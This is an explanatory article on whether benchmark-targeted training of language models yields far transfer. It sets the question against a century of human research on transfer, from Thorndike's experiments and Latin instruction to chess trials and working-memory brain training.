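# Does benchmark training produce far transfer in language models?

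## What far transfer means, and how models are trained toward benchmarks

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on performance at another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, largely because schooling depends on it. Few pupils do textbook exercises after they leave school, so what they learn has to help them with other tasks. Transfer is now also a question for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They often train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks to raise its score. Researchers disagree about how much the model also improves at other tasks.

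Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 problems from recent mathematics competitions for school students. Its developer trains it on thousands of other competition problems, none of them in the test, and it then solves 60. The developer knows that the model solves 30 more of these hundred problems, but doesn't yet know whether it has become better at mathematics or reasoning in general. The model might also be better at university algebra or at finding the fault in a computer program, or it might be no better at either, or worse.

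### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that closely resemble the trained one. Far transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that share little visible content or format with the trained task. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) illustrates near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car whose design is much like that of earlier ones, and far transfer with a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to investment or politics. Transfer can also be negative, as when people learning a foreign language keep using their native language's word order.

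Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no strict measure of distance. Even the line between learning and transfer is blurred, since every later occasion differs from the lesson in some way, if only in the time of day. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. Researchers have retold it as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically identical rules. The two puzzles look very different but have almost the same structure, and Perkins and Salomon leave open whether solving the monster puzzle after learning the ring puzzle counts as near or far transfer.

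Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed loose usage of this sort for the lack of progress in a hundred years of argument, saying that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges". They proposed nine dimensions on which studies of transfer can vary. Three concern what the learner carries over: how specific the skill is, from a fixed routine to a general principle; what change in performance the researcher looks for, such as speed or accuracy; and how much the learner has to recall without a prompt. The other six concern context. A student who learns about averages in a mathematics class may need them again in biology (knowledge domain), at home (physical context), a year later (temporal context), when comparing phone contracts rather than doing schoolwork (functional context), in a group (social context), or in conversation instead of on paper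 (modality).

A single study can test far transfer on one of these dimensions and near transfer on the rest. One experiment might find transfer from algebra to physics in the same classroom on the same afternoon, while another finds none from algebra class to the supermarket a year later. These results do not contradict each other, but a review could include both as studies of far transfer. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), for example, describes a theory in which far transfer runs from school subjects to settings outside school, a difference more of place and purpose than of subject. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is a mistake to try to estimate a single overall effect size for far transfer.

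Some of their dimensions fit language models better than others. Subject matter and format apply directly. So does function, because an exam question with one right answer differs from a colleague's vague request whether a person or a model has to respond. Physical place has no exact counterpart. The closest is probably the software around the model, with its instructions and tools, which Lambert calls the harness in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Time also works differently, because a finished model does not forget as time passes, although further training can overwrite what it learned earlier.

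### Four distances from competition mathematics

For the model that went from 30 problems to 60, it helps to fix four distances.

The closest tasks are new problems of the same kind, such as next year's competition, with the same topics and single-number answers. Other mathematics is farther away, such as an exercise in linear algebra or a proof, where the answer must be an argument and not just a number. Other reasoning, such as coding or science, is farther still. Fixing a program that crashes or answering a question about a chemical reaction has little visible content in common with a competition problem, but the answer can still be checked, and many benchmarks exist for such tasks. The farthest tasks are those that no test covers, such as advising a shop owner on whether to change suppliers, or a scientist on which of five ideas deserves the next six months. These tasks have no answer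 key, and the person who asked may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

Near transfer is success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and far transfer is success at coding, science or unscored work. Other mathematics falls between the two, depending on its format. A textbook problem with a numerical answer is much closer to the training than a proof is. Unscored work is the hardest of these to study because researchers have to find people to judge the results instead of running a benchmark.

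Finer scales are possible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built one for competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs that must pass a set of hidden tests. They began with 64 training problems and made test versions of each at growing distance:

- the original problem with its solution in the language Python, to test recall
- the same problem, with the answer now due in another language, C++
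- the same task inside a completely new story (the monsters and globes again, in effect)
- a different problem that calls for the same family of algorithm
- a recent contest problem with no deliberate link to the original

To check the order of the levels, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the wording at each level was to the original (identical texts score 1). The new stories scored 0.51, the problems from the same family 0.37 and the unlinked problems 0.35. The last two scores are nearly equal, so the type of algorithm separates those levels, not the wording. The problems also get harder with distance, from an average rating of 1706 for the originals to 2076 for the unlinked ones, so a low score on the unlinked problems could reflect difficulty as well as distance. The paper partly addresses this by reporting gains over the untrained model at each level and dividing each gain by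 the room left for improvement. A rise from 20% to 40% then counts the same as a rise from 80% to 85%, because each closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

Their scale covers only one kind of task, so what they call far transfer, success on other contest problems, is near transfer by the definitions above. Disagreements about how far training transfers sometimes come only from this difference in labels.

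### Pretraining, post-training and scores

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions across a very large corpus. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the words that actually came next more likely. The pretrained model can continue a text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Lambert describes how testers had to put several solved examples before a question so that the model would continue the pattern.

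Developers call this a base model. Researchers who study transfer use the term slightly more broadly, to mean the model before the training whose effect they want to measure. This is usually the model straight after pretraining, but Zhang and colleagues start from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that had already gone through a good deal of further training. The choice affects the result, because a skill the model had from the start cannot show up as a gain.

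Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so test results influence training even when the training data contains no test questions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked examples. For competition mathematics, these are problems with full written solutions, and the model learns to predict the solutions word by word, much as it learned to predict other text.

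Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need written solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. A common version learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Several of them said that a useful task is one the model already solves in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128.

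The tasks, the tools the model may use on them and the automatic grader together make up an environment. Mathematics hardly needs one, since the model only has to write and the grader only has to compare two numbers. Coding needs a more elaborate one. Barber and Denain describe an environment containing a software project with a bug. The model can read files and run programs, and the grader checks whether tests that used to fail now pass. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program or a travel site.

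Scores come in two main forms. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@N is the share that it solves at least once in N attempts. Simply making N attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number, M, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem they then compute

Pass@N = 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that N attempts, drawn at random from the M, are all failures. With ten attempts of which two are correct, Pass@1 is 0.20 and Pass@5 is about 0.78. The final score is the average over all problems.

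Two models with the same Pass@1 can have very different Pass@10 scores. If one model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on about half its attempts, both have a Pass@1 of about 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores about 99.9%. Training the second model to succeed on every attempt would double its Pass@1 but barely change its Pass@10.

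### From benchmark to training environment

A benchmark with an automatic grader consists of tasks and a rule that turns each answer into a score, which is also what RL requires. To train on the benchmark, a developer needs only to pass the score to the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Barber and Denain say the same environment can be used for RL, benchmarking, and SFT on the model's own successful attempts. Lambert points to a public collection of more than 2,500 environments that can also serve as tests, and sees the field moving toward shared code for training and testing.

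Developers can train toward a benchmark without having its test questions. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose problems often serve as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999, and decades of past papers are public. A developer can set aside one year as the test and train on the others, using a simple program to grade the answers. Some benchmarks come with a portion for training. Lambert mentions two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and considers it rational for a laboratory to train on those portions if it does not use the benchmark to track its progress. He adds that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it worked to improve on, so outsiders cannot tell how much targeted training contributed to a high score. Some critics claim that developers design their training tasks around the tests.

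The grader also determines which skills are easy to train. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and they report that laboratories have since moved on to office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets. Advice to the shop owner about suppliers has no comparable grader. Training on mathematics could improve a model's advice only through far transfer.

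### Three claims about a higher score

When the developer reports the rise from 30 problems to 60, the report could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the target score rose, and rerunning the test is enough to confirm it. A stronger claim is that the model got better at solving competition problems. But the model may have only learned to put its final number where the grader looks for it, or picked up a trick suited to one contest's problems. Testing it on new problems, and on old problems with different wording or another form of answer, would help distinguish these explanations. The strongest claim is that general ability rose, and evidence for it has to come from coding, science and unscored work, with the base model as the comparison.

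People too can get better at a test without improving the general ability it is used to measure. The National Research Council recounts the case of a college student who practised repeating strings of digits, a task psychologists use to measure short-term memory, until he could recall far longer strings than almost anyone else. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could recall only about seven, an ordinary result, so his short-term memory in general had not improved.

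A test can predict well among people who have not practised for it and stop doing so once they have. People who read a lot pick up words, so a vocabulary test gives some indication of how well a person reads, but someone who memorizes the word list will do better on the test and read no better than before. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016), a review of commercial brain games, sets out the reasoning that overlooks this problem and tempts people to move from the weakest claim to the strongest: tests of cognitive ability predict success in study and work, that success depends on the abilities, so practising the abilities should bring more success. The review treats a test's use as a measure and its use as a training tool as separate matters, each needing its own evidence. Conversely, a benchmark that has become useless as a measure, because everyone trains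 on tasks like it, may still be good for training.

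## Latin, geometry and chess: whether hard study trains the mind in general

Until about 1900, most educators believed that hard study improves the mind as a whole. Their doctrine, formal discipline, held that the mind has a few faculties, such as memory, attention, observation and reasoning, and that a demanding subject strengthens them as exercise strengthens a muscle. On this view, a pupil who later forgot every Latin verb would still reason better in law or business.

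The American psychologist Edward Thorndike collected statements of the doctrine from about fifty books on psychology and teaching for his *Educational Psychology* (1903). R. N. Roark told teachers that "whatever strengthens one faculty indirectly strengthens all the others". R. Wormell wrote that mathematics teaches pupils to concentrate and to separate tangled ideas, and that these habits soon spread to their other studies and to ordinary life.

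This belief helped justify a good deal of school time. TIME's *Education* reported that 94% of 20,500 American secondary schools offered Latin in 1923–24, and that nearly a million pupils took it. According to Educational Psychology Interactive's *Efficacy of Latin Studies in the Information Age*, supporters expected Latin to improve pupils' English and make their thinking more logical and precise. Better English would be fairly near transfer, because so many English words come from Latin, while more logical thinking would be far transfer.

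### Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments

William James had already tested the doctrine on himself, as he reported in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He learned 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem in about 132 minutes, spent 38 days memorizing the first book of *Paradise Lost*, and then learned another 158 lines of the Hugo poem in about 151 minutes. He blamed tiredness for the slower time, but he had no evidence that the training had helped.

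In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth used more people and simpler tasks. Six people guessed the areas of about 125 pieces of paper, including rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each guess, and took the first test again.

All six people improved at judging the rectangles they practised on. On other shapes of similar size, one person's average error fell by 81% and three people's fell by 17 to 30%, but the other two got worse, by 18% and 75%. One of those two also got slightly worse at rectangles of the trained shape once the corrections stopped. Thorndike and Woodworth said the 81% improvement came about because that person had noticed a constant error in the practice guesses and still allowed for it when judging triangles and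 circles.

Lines and weights gave equally mixed results. One person practised on lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until the total error fell to 22% of its original level, but the same person's total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Another practised on the 6- to 12-inch lines and then cut the error on longer ones by 71%. Thorndike and Woodworth also describe a third person, who had only a vague idea of how big a square centimetre was. Looking at sample squares for two minutes reduced her average error on four small shapes from 22.7 to 8.8 square centimetres, and twenty-eight rounds of training then reduced it only to 6.0, so most of her improvement came from learning the size of the unit.

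Other people practised marking certain words on a printed page. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one person worked 30% faster with half the errors. When marking other parts of speech, the same person became slightly faster, but the errors rose from 15 to 50. Five people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. When they switched to other pairs of letters, their accuracy improved most on pairs that included an *e* or an *s*.

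Thorndike and Woodworth rightly called these experiments rough. There were only a handful of subjects, and the tests before and after training were rarely equally hard. To measure the effect of simply repeating a test, they retested eight untrained people on three of the word-marking tests. These people worked 5 to 14% faster the second time but missed more words. A defender of Latin could also object that four hours of crossing out verbs is very different from four years of reading Virgil.

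### The theory of identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one activity probably improves another only where the two have identical elements. Practice at addition, for example, should improve long multiplication, which includes addition.

1. An activity is a bundle of parts. To multiply 37 by 24 on paper, a pupil recalls times tables, carries digits, keeps columns straight and adds.
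2. Training changes particular parts. A month of practice at addition makes the pupil quicker at adding and carrying.
3. Another activity improves only as far as it uses the changed parts. If adding takes up a third of the time in a long multiplication, and practice halves that time, the whole multiplication takes a sixth less time.
4. An activity that uses none of the changed parts stays as it was. It may even get worse if a new habit interferes, which is perhaps what happened to the person who had practised marking verbs.

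Under this theory, there is no general power of calculation that addition could strengthen and chess could use. But Thorndike counted methods, general principles and aims among the elements. Allowing for one's own constant error is a method, for example, and it carried over from rectangles to circles. Far transfer can therefore happen if the learner takes away something that the distant task also uses.

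The weakness of Thorndike's theory of identical elements is that nobody has a way to list the elements of an activity in advance. A supporter can therefore explain any result afterwards, by finding a shared element if training transferred or saying there was none if it didn't. Charles Judd, a psychologist who thought that transfer came from understanding general principles, described an experiment in 1908 that shows the problem. Boys threw darts at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light, and some of them had learned why. With the target 12 inches down, both groups were equally slow to learn. When the experimenters raised it to 4 inches, the boys who had learned about refraction adapted much faster, though both groups had had the same practice. Judd credited their understanding, but a follower of Thorndike could call the principle of refraction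 one more identical element.

### School subjects

Studies of real courses found a similar pattern. Harold Rugg (1916) tested 326 engineering students before and after a semester of descriptive geometry, the drawing of solid objects on flat paper, and compared them with 78 students who did not take it. The geometry students gained 48.5 points more than the others on a test about geometrical objects and 19.4 points more on one that involved picturing letters. On two arithmetic tests, they gained 15.8 points more and 1.1 points less. The training transferred beyond the course's own exercises, but less reliably as the content became less like geometry, and a third of the students showed no transfer.

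A. S. Perkins (1914) reported that commercial pupils who learned how English words derive from Latin averaged 61% on tests of English words, against 32% for pupils who took a modern language. The test words included "benevolence" and "legible", which a Latin pupil can partly work out from the roots. Perkins also had no scores from before the course, so the Latin pupils may already have been ahead.

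Thorndike's *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924) was a far larger test. More than 8,000 high school pupils took an intelligence test at the beginning and end of a school year, and Thorndike estimated how many points each subject added to the gain. He and two colleagues repeated the study with 5,000 more pupils. These were the estimates for some groups of subjects:

| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
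|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | 0.27 | 5.50 | 2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | 2.64 | 2.77 | 2.71 |
| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Physical training | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Latin, French | 1.64 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

Mathematics ranked first by a small margin, and bookkeeping did nearly as well. Latin and French tied with physical training. The estimate for civics and economics rose by more than five points between the two studies, more than the gap between the best and worst subjects in the average column. Thorndike concluded that a pupil's initial ability mattered far more than the choice of subjects.

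Thorndike also explained why the doctrine had seemed obvious. Schools had long sent their ablest pupils to Latin and Greek, so people who had studied them tended to think well. If the ablest pupils all took physical education and dramatic art, he wrote, those subjects would seem to make good thinkers too. In the same year, Harvard's Professor Greene argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Classics Coming Back Declares Prof Greene* (1924) that classics "sharpens the wits". He pointed out that most of the college's top students concentrated in classics and that 75% of classics students tried for distinction. Both facts would also be true if classics attracted ambitious students but didn't improve their thinking. Thorndike's pupils had chosen their subjects too, but he could at least compare their scores with their own earlier ones.

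### Chess

Chess is now recommended for some of the reasons Latin once was. Its promoters say that it teaches children to plan ahead, concentrate and solve problems, and that these abilities help them at school. Sir Peter Lampl, chairman of the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, said in *EEF announces eight new grants* that chess had given him "important thinking skills".

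Chess masters score above the general population on intelligence tests, on average, but chess may not be the cause. Suppose a thousand children take up chess and it has no effect on their intelligence. The quicker learners win more often and enjoy it more, and many of the others give up. After ten years the remaining players are brighter than average, and the masters among them are probably brighter still. Family background could add to the difference if educated parents are more likely both to pay for chess lessons and to help with homework. Comparisons between finished language models have the same weakness, since a model good at both competition mathematics and coding may owe both to a larger pretraining run. To find out what chess does, researchers have to teach it to some children and not to others, with the groups preferably chosen at random.

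Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies with about 5,200 pupils. Pupils taught chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The advantage was 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

The 24 studies behind that result were weak. None combined random assignment and tests before and after with both an ordinary comparison group and an active control, a group that gets a different but equally engaging activity. Without an active control, a gain may come from a new teacher, the novelty of the lessons or the pupils' expectation that they will improve. Sala and Gobet found in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that better-designed studies showed smaller effects for chess, music lessons and working-memory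 training.

They also ran an experiment with an active control, in which 233 Italian schoolchildren had 25 hours of chess, played checkers or had their usual lessons. The three groups did not differ significantly in solving mathematical problems afterwards. A smaller experiment, with the board game Go in place of checkers, found no significant difference either.

The largest test, in England, covered 100 schools and 4,009 pupils in Year 5 (ages nine to ten), according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*. A lottery decided which schools got chess. Those schools were to teach it for an hour a week over 30 weeks, during the school day and usually in place of a subject such as music or physical education. A year later, the researchers compared the pupils' results in the national tests at the end of primary school. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017), in *Does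 teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?*, found no effect on mathematics, reading or science. In mathematics, the difference between the groups was about 0.01 standard deviations.

The comparison schools carried on as usual, so any benefit from novelty or enthusiasm would have favoured chess. A trial of this size could miss a very small effect, but probably not one as large as the average in the 2016 review. Pupils may have made a short-lived gain that faded during the year's delay, but that would do little to support formal discipline, whose defenders promised a lasting improvement of the mind. Thirty hours is also a small amount of training, and the trial does not show what ten years of serious play would do.

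### Arithmetic in the market and in school

Chess and mathematics look different, so a failure to transfer between them is not very surprising. It is more surprising when a skill learned in one setting fails to carry over to the same subject in another.

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. A child selling onions at 30 rupees a kilo has to work out at once that 800 grams cost 24 rupees and that a customer with a 100-rupee note is owed 76. Nearly all of the 1,436 working children could do complex sums like this at work. They were also good at made-up market problems, so they had not just memorized their own prices. But they could not solve equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form used at school.

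Children from nearby schools who had no market experience did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. They relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining several operations. Banerjee and colleagues did not assign children to markets or classrooms, so the two groups may differ in other ways. This matters less when comparing the working children's two sets of results, because both come from the same children.

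The two kinds of sum are mathematically identical, but the children solved them differently. The sellers broke amounts into convenient pieces in their heads, and the pupils followed written steps. Thorndike's theory can accommodate this if the elements are what a person does, not what the tasks have in common on paper. This reading also makes transfer harder to predict, because comparing the tasks doesn't show which methods the learners use.

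### Statistics and logic

The best evidence against the pessimists comes from teaching people rules of reasoning. Lehman and Nisbett (1990), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Undergraduate Training on Reasoning*, tested University of Michigan students in their first year and again in their fourth. Some questions required a statistical explanation of everyday events, such as why a baseball player often has a brilliant first season and a more ordinary second one. (An exceptional season usually includes some luck, which seldom repeats itself.) Students of psychology and other social sciences improved a great deal on these questions, while students of natural science and the humanities improved less. The natural science and humanities students did improve a great deal on problems in conditional logic.

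These students had chosen their own subjects, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses psychology. But the gains fit what each group had studied. Social science students often encounter small samples and misleading comparisons, and they got better at noticing them.

An earlier study by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) changed the setting as well. They telephoned students from a statistics course at home for what seemed to be an opinion survey about sports. Students interviewed at the end of the course gave statistical answers to some questions more often than those interviewed at the beginning. Of the dimensions that Barnett and Ceci proposed, the subject, place and purpose had all changed, and nobody had told the students to use what they had learned.

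Logic lessons have had less success. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" did not significantly improve performance on Wason selection tasks. In the usual version, a person sees four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, caution that this result is hard to interpret, because the problems came in varying contexts and some researchers doubt that the task measures conditional reasoning at all.

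Attridge and Inglis followed English students who had chosen to continue with either mathematics or English literature after the age of 16. Their test asked which conclusions follow from an "if" statement. Take the rule "if it is Monday, the museum is closed":

- It is Monday, so the museum is closed. (valid)
- It is not Monday, so the museum is open. (invalid)
- The museum is closed, so it is Monday. (invalid)
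- The museum is open, so it is not Monday. (valid; logicians call it *modus tollens*)

After a year the mathematics students' reasoning had changed more than the literature students', although nobody had taught them conditional logic. They had become better at rejecting the two invalid conclusions but no better at *modus tollens*. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020), a review of this research, reports that English mathematics students became less likely to accept *modus tollens*, and that a second study confirmed this. The change may reflect what students do in mathematics. They often start from an assumption and work forward, and they lose marks if they confuse a statement with its converse. School mathematics gives them less practice at arguing backwards from a false conclusion. A single overall score for "logical reasoning" would have hidden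 the decline in *modus tollens*.

### What the pessimist may fairly conclude

The human evidence supports pessimism about formal discipline itself. Studying a subject does not improve the mind in general just because the subject is hard, and nobody has shown that Latin, geometry or chess does so by much. Anyone who claims that a new kind of training does should have to say what the learner gains and which other tasks use it. For language models, this means identifying what competition mathematics has in common with a task such as finding a bug.

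Training can reach distant tasks, as when the statistics students used a rule from the classroom in a telephone call about baseball. These studies also don't rule out small effects, or larger ones from much longer and more varied study. Most of the failures to transfer followed a year or less of training in one activity, and there is evidence that additional years of ordinary schooling, which covers many subjects, raise IQ scores.

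## Brain training and what better controls did to its results

Brain training exercises aim to improve memory, attention or speed of thought directly, so that every task that depends on these abilities becomes easier. People who recommend Latin or chess, by contrast, expect the mind to benefit as a by-product of learning them. The exercises use simple materials such as letters and squares. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on brain training, most of them in the past 25 years. The early results were encouraging, but most later results, from experiments with better comparison groups, were not.

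### The n-back task

Many of these experiments train working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and work with them. In one popular exercise, the n-back task, a person hears a series of letters and responds whenever a letter is the same as the one *n* places earlier. In the series K, T, K, B, T, B, the second K and the second B are matches when *n* is 2, and only the second T is a match when *n* is 3. In the dual version, the person also watches a square move around a screen and responds when its position matches the one *n* places earlier. A new letter and a new position come every three seconds. The program raises *n* after a good round and lowers it after a poor one, so the task stays difficult.

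Researchers hoped that this exercise would raise fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. They often measure it with matrix tests, which show a grid of abstract patterns with one piece missing. One rule may determine the shapes, another may determine the shading, and a third may determine the number of lines. Someone who forgets the first rule while working out the third will probably choose the wrong piece.

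People with better working memory also tend to score higher on fluid intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* sets out the argument that if working memory limits fluid intelligence, training that enlarges working memory should improve reasoning too. But the two abilities share only about half their variance, according to Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, so training could improve the part of working memory that is unrelated to reasoning.

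### The 2008 experiment

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported the benefit this argument predicts. Yong (2008), in *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence*, explains that half of the 70 students practised the dual n-back for about half an hour a day. Some trained for 8 days and others for 12, 17 or 19. The trained students gained more on a matrix test than the untrained ones, and longer training seemed to bring larger gains. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising intelligence tests. Several commercial programs, including Lumosity, later used the task.

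The experiment combined four small ones, with 7 to 11 people in each group. Redick and colleagues point out that the 8-day students took a different matrix test from the rest, and the 19-day students had 20 minutes for theirs while the 12- and 17-day students had 10. These differences could explain part of the apparent benefit of longer training. On their own, the 8-day and 12-day experiments showed no significant transfer.

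In 2010 Jaeggi's group gave a larger sample two matrix tests. On one, the dual n-back group gained 0.98 standard deviations and the untrained group 0.10. On the other, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, not a significant difference. Psychologists use both tests to measure the same ability, so a study that used only one might have reported a very large effect or none. *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change* (von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues, 2022) recommends several tests per ability for this reason. If the only memory test uses letters, a higher score may just mean that people have become better with letters.

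### What a comparison group removes

People often score higher the second time they take a test, even if they have done nothing in between. To remove this retest effect, researchers subtract the comparison group's gain from the trained group's. The usual effect size, leaving out a small correction for sample size, is

g = [(trained after − trained before) − (control after − control before)] / SD

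where SD is the standard deviation of the scores before training. Suppose trained students go from 9 correct answers to 11.5, untrained students go from 9 to 10, and the standard deviation is 3. The effect size is (2.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.5.

This calculation does not remove the effects of novelty and expectation, so researchers need an active control here, as in the chess studies. Suppose a third group spends the same hours on an equally demanding exercise that makes little use of working memory, and goes from 9 to 11. Compared with this group, the effect of working-memory training is only (2.5 − 2) / 3, or about 0.17. Two thirds of the original effect came from something else. (Sham rewards, which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right, can play a similar part in experiments on language models.)

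*Brain training improves recovery after stroke but waiting list improves equally* reports a trial of a commercial program with stroke patients. Patients who used the program got better at its exercises and at several other tests, and they were still better four weeks later. Patients in an active control group and on a waiting list improved about as much. The researchers acknowledge that without these groups they would have wrongly concluded that the program worked.

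Researchers have to choose the control exercise carefully. If it also trains working memory, it can hide a real benefit, and if it is dull or obviously pointless, participants won't expect it to help. Including an untrained group also helps.

### Replications with active controls

Redick and colleagues used both kinds of control. Of their 73 participants, most of them students, 24 practised the dual n-back for 20 sessions, 29 practised visual search, and 20 had no training. The visual search group had to find an F among Es and Ts and report which way it faced, and the display grew as they improved. Earlier studies with more than 500 people had found no relation between working memory and this kind of search. The experimenters did not tell any participants that the study was about training.

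Everyone took 17 tests before training, halfway through and at the end. Eight of them measured fluid intelligence, and the others covered multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed. Both trained groups got better at their own exercise, and 22 of the 24 people in the n-back group reached a higher *n* in the last session than in the first. But neither group gained significantly more than the untrained people on any of the 17 tests. The n-back group did not improve more even on two other tests of working memory. Gains from the visual search exercise cannot have masked a benefit of n-back training, because the n-back group did not beat the untrained group either.

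Many participants believed otherwise. Ten of the 23 n-back trainees who answered the question said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other people. One trainee mentioned memorizing orders at work. Even sincere reports like these are therefore weak evidence for a training programme.

Three of the experiment's reasoning tests had only five or six questions, and most people were already close to full marks. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but may have been too small to detect a small one.

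Other laboratories had similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or an exercise in tracking moving objects. They were still better at the exercise they had practiced six months later, but neither group improved more than untrained people on anything else. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a six-week online trial in which scores on several intelligence tests rose about as much in the untrained group as in the trained ones. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports a trial of a commercial app with 103 older participants. After three months, those who had used the app were better at its games but had gained no more than an active control group on other tests, even those that resembled the games.

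### The BBC's online experiment

The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues had already looked for effects that small studies might miss, in a much larger experiment published in 2010. They organized six weeks of online training with the BBC. Scientific American's *No gain from brain training* reported that 11,430 volunteers aged 18 to 60 completed it. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, another practised the memory, attention and mathematics exercises typical of commercial programs, and a control group searched the internet for answers to obscure questions.

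With so many people, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers reported effect sizes instead. The effect sizes were large on the trained tasks, starting at 0.73, according to Alzforum's *Brain Training Falls Short in Big Online Experiment*. The gains were tiny on four general tests of reasoning, memory and learning, and people who had only searched the internet gained as much, according to National Geographic's *Brain-training games get a D at brain-training tests*. Even people who had practised reasoning did no better on the reasoning test.

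The main weakness is the amount of training. The analysis included anyone who completed at least two sessions, and *Online games training aging brains* criticizes the low compliance. The experiment is good evidence that casual use of such games does little for general ability, but it does not rule out a benefit from months of regular practice.

### Pooling the experiments

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis (a meta-analysis of meta-analyses) that combined ten sets of studies, with 332 samples and 21,968 people. Four sets covered working-memory training in children with learning disabilities, children without them, adults and older people. The other six covered video games, music, chess and games that include physical exercise. It included only studies that had a control group, tested participants before training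 and did not let them volunteer for the training group.

Selective publication was a serious problem because most studies were small. The typical experiment had about 20 people per group. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant result would be more than twice the true size. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the average of the published studies would also be too high. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and almost none had that many.

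To correct for this, Sala and colleagues looked at how the effects varied with the precision of the studies. Suppose that very imprecise studies, with a standard error of 0.3, find an average effect of 0.35, and more precise ones, with a standard error of 0.1, find 0.12. A straight line through these two points gives an effect of almost zero at a standard error of zero, which is the estimate for a perfectly precise study. They fitted such lines or curves to each set of studies, and used another method where the results were implausible.

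Their average effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Studies included | Working-memory training, near transfer | Working-memory training, far transfer | All programmes, far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for selective publication | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active controls only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active controls only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

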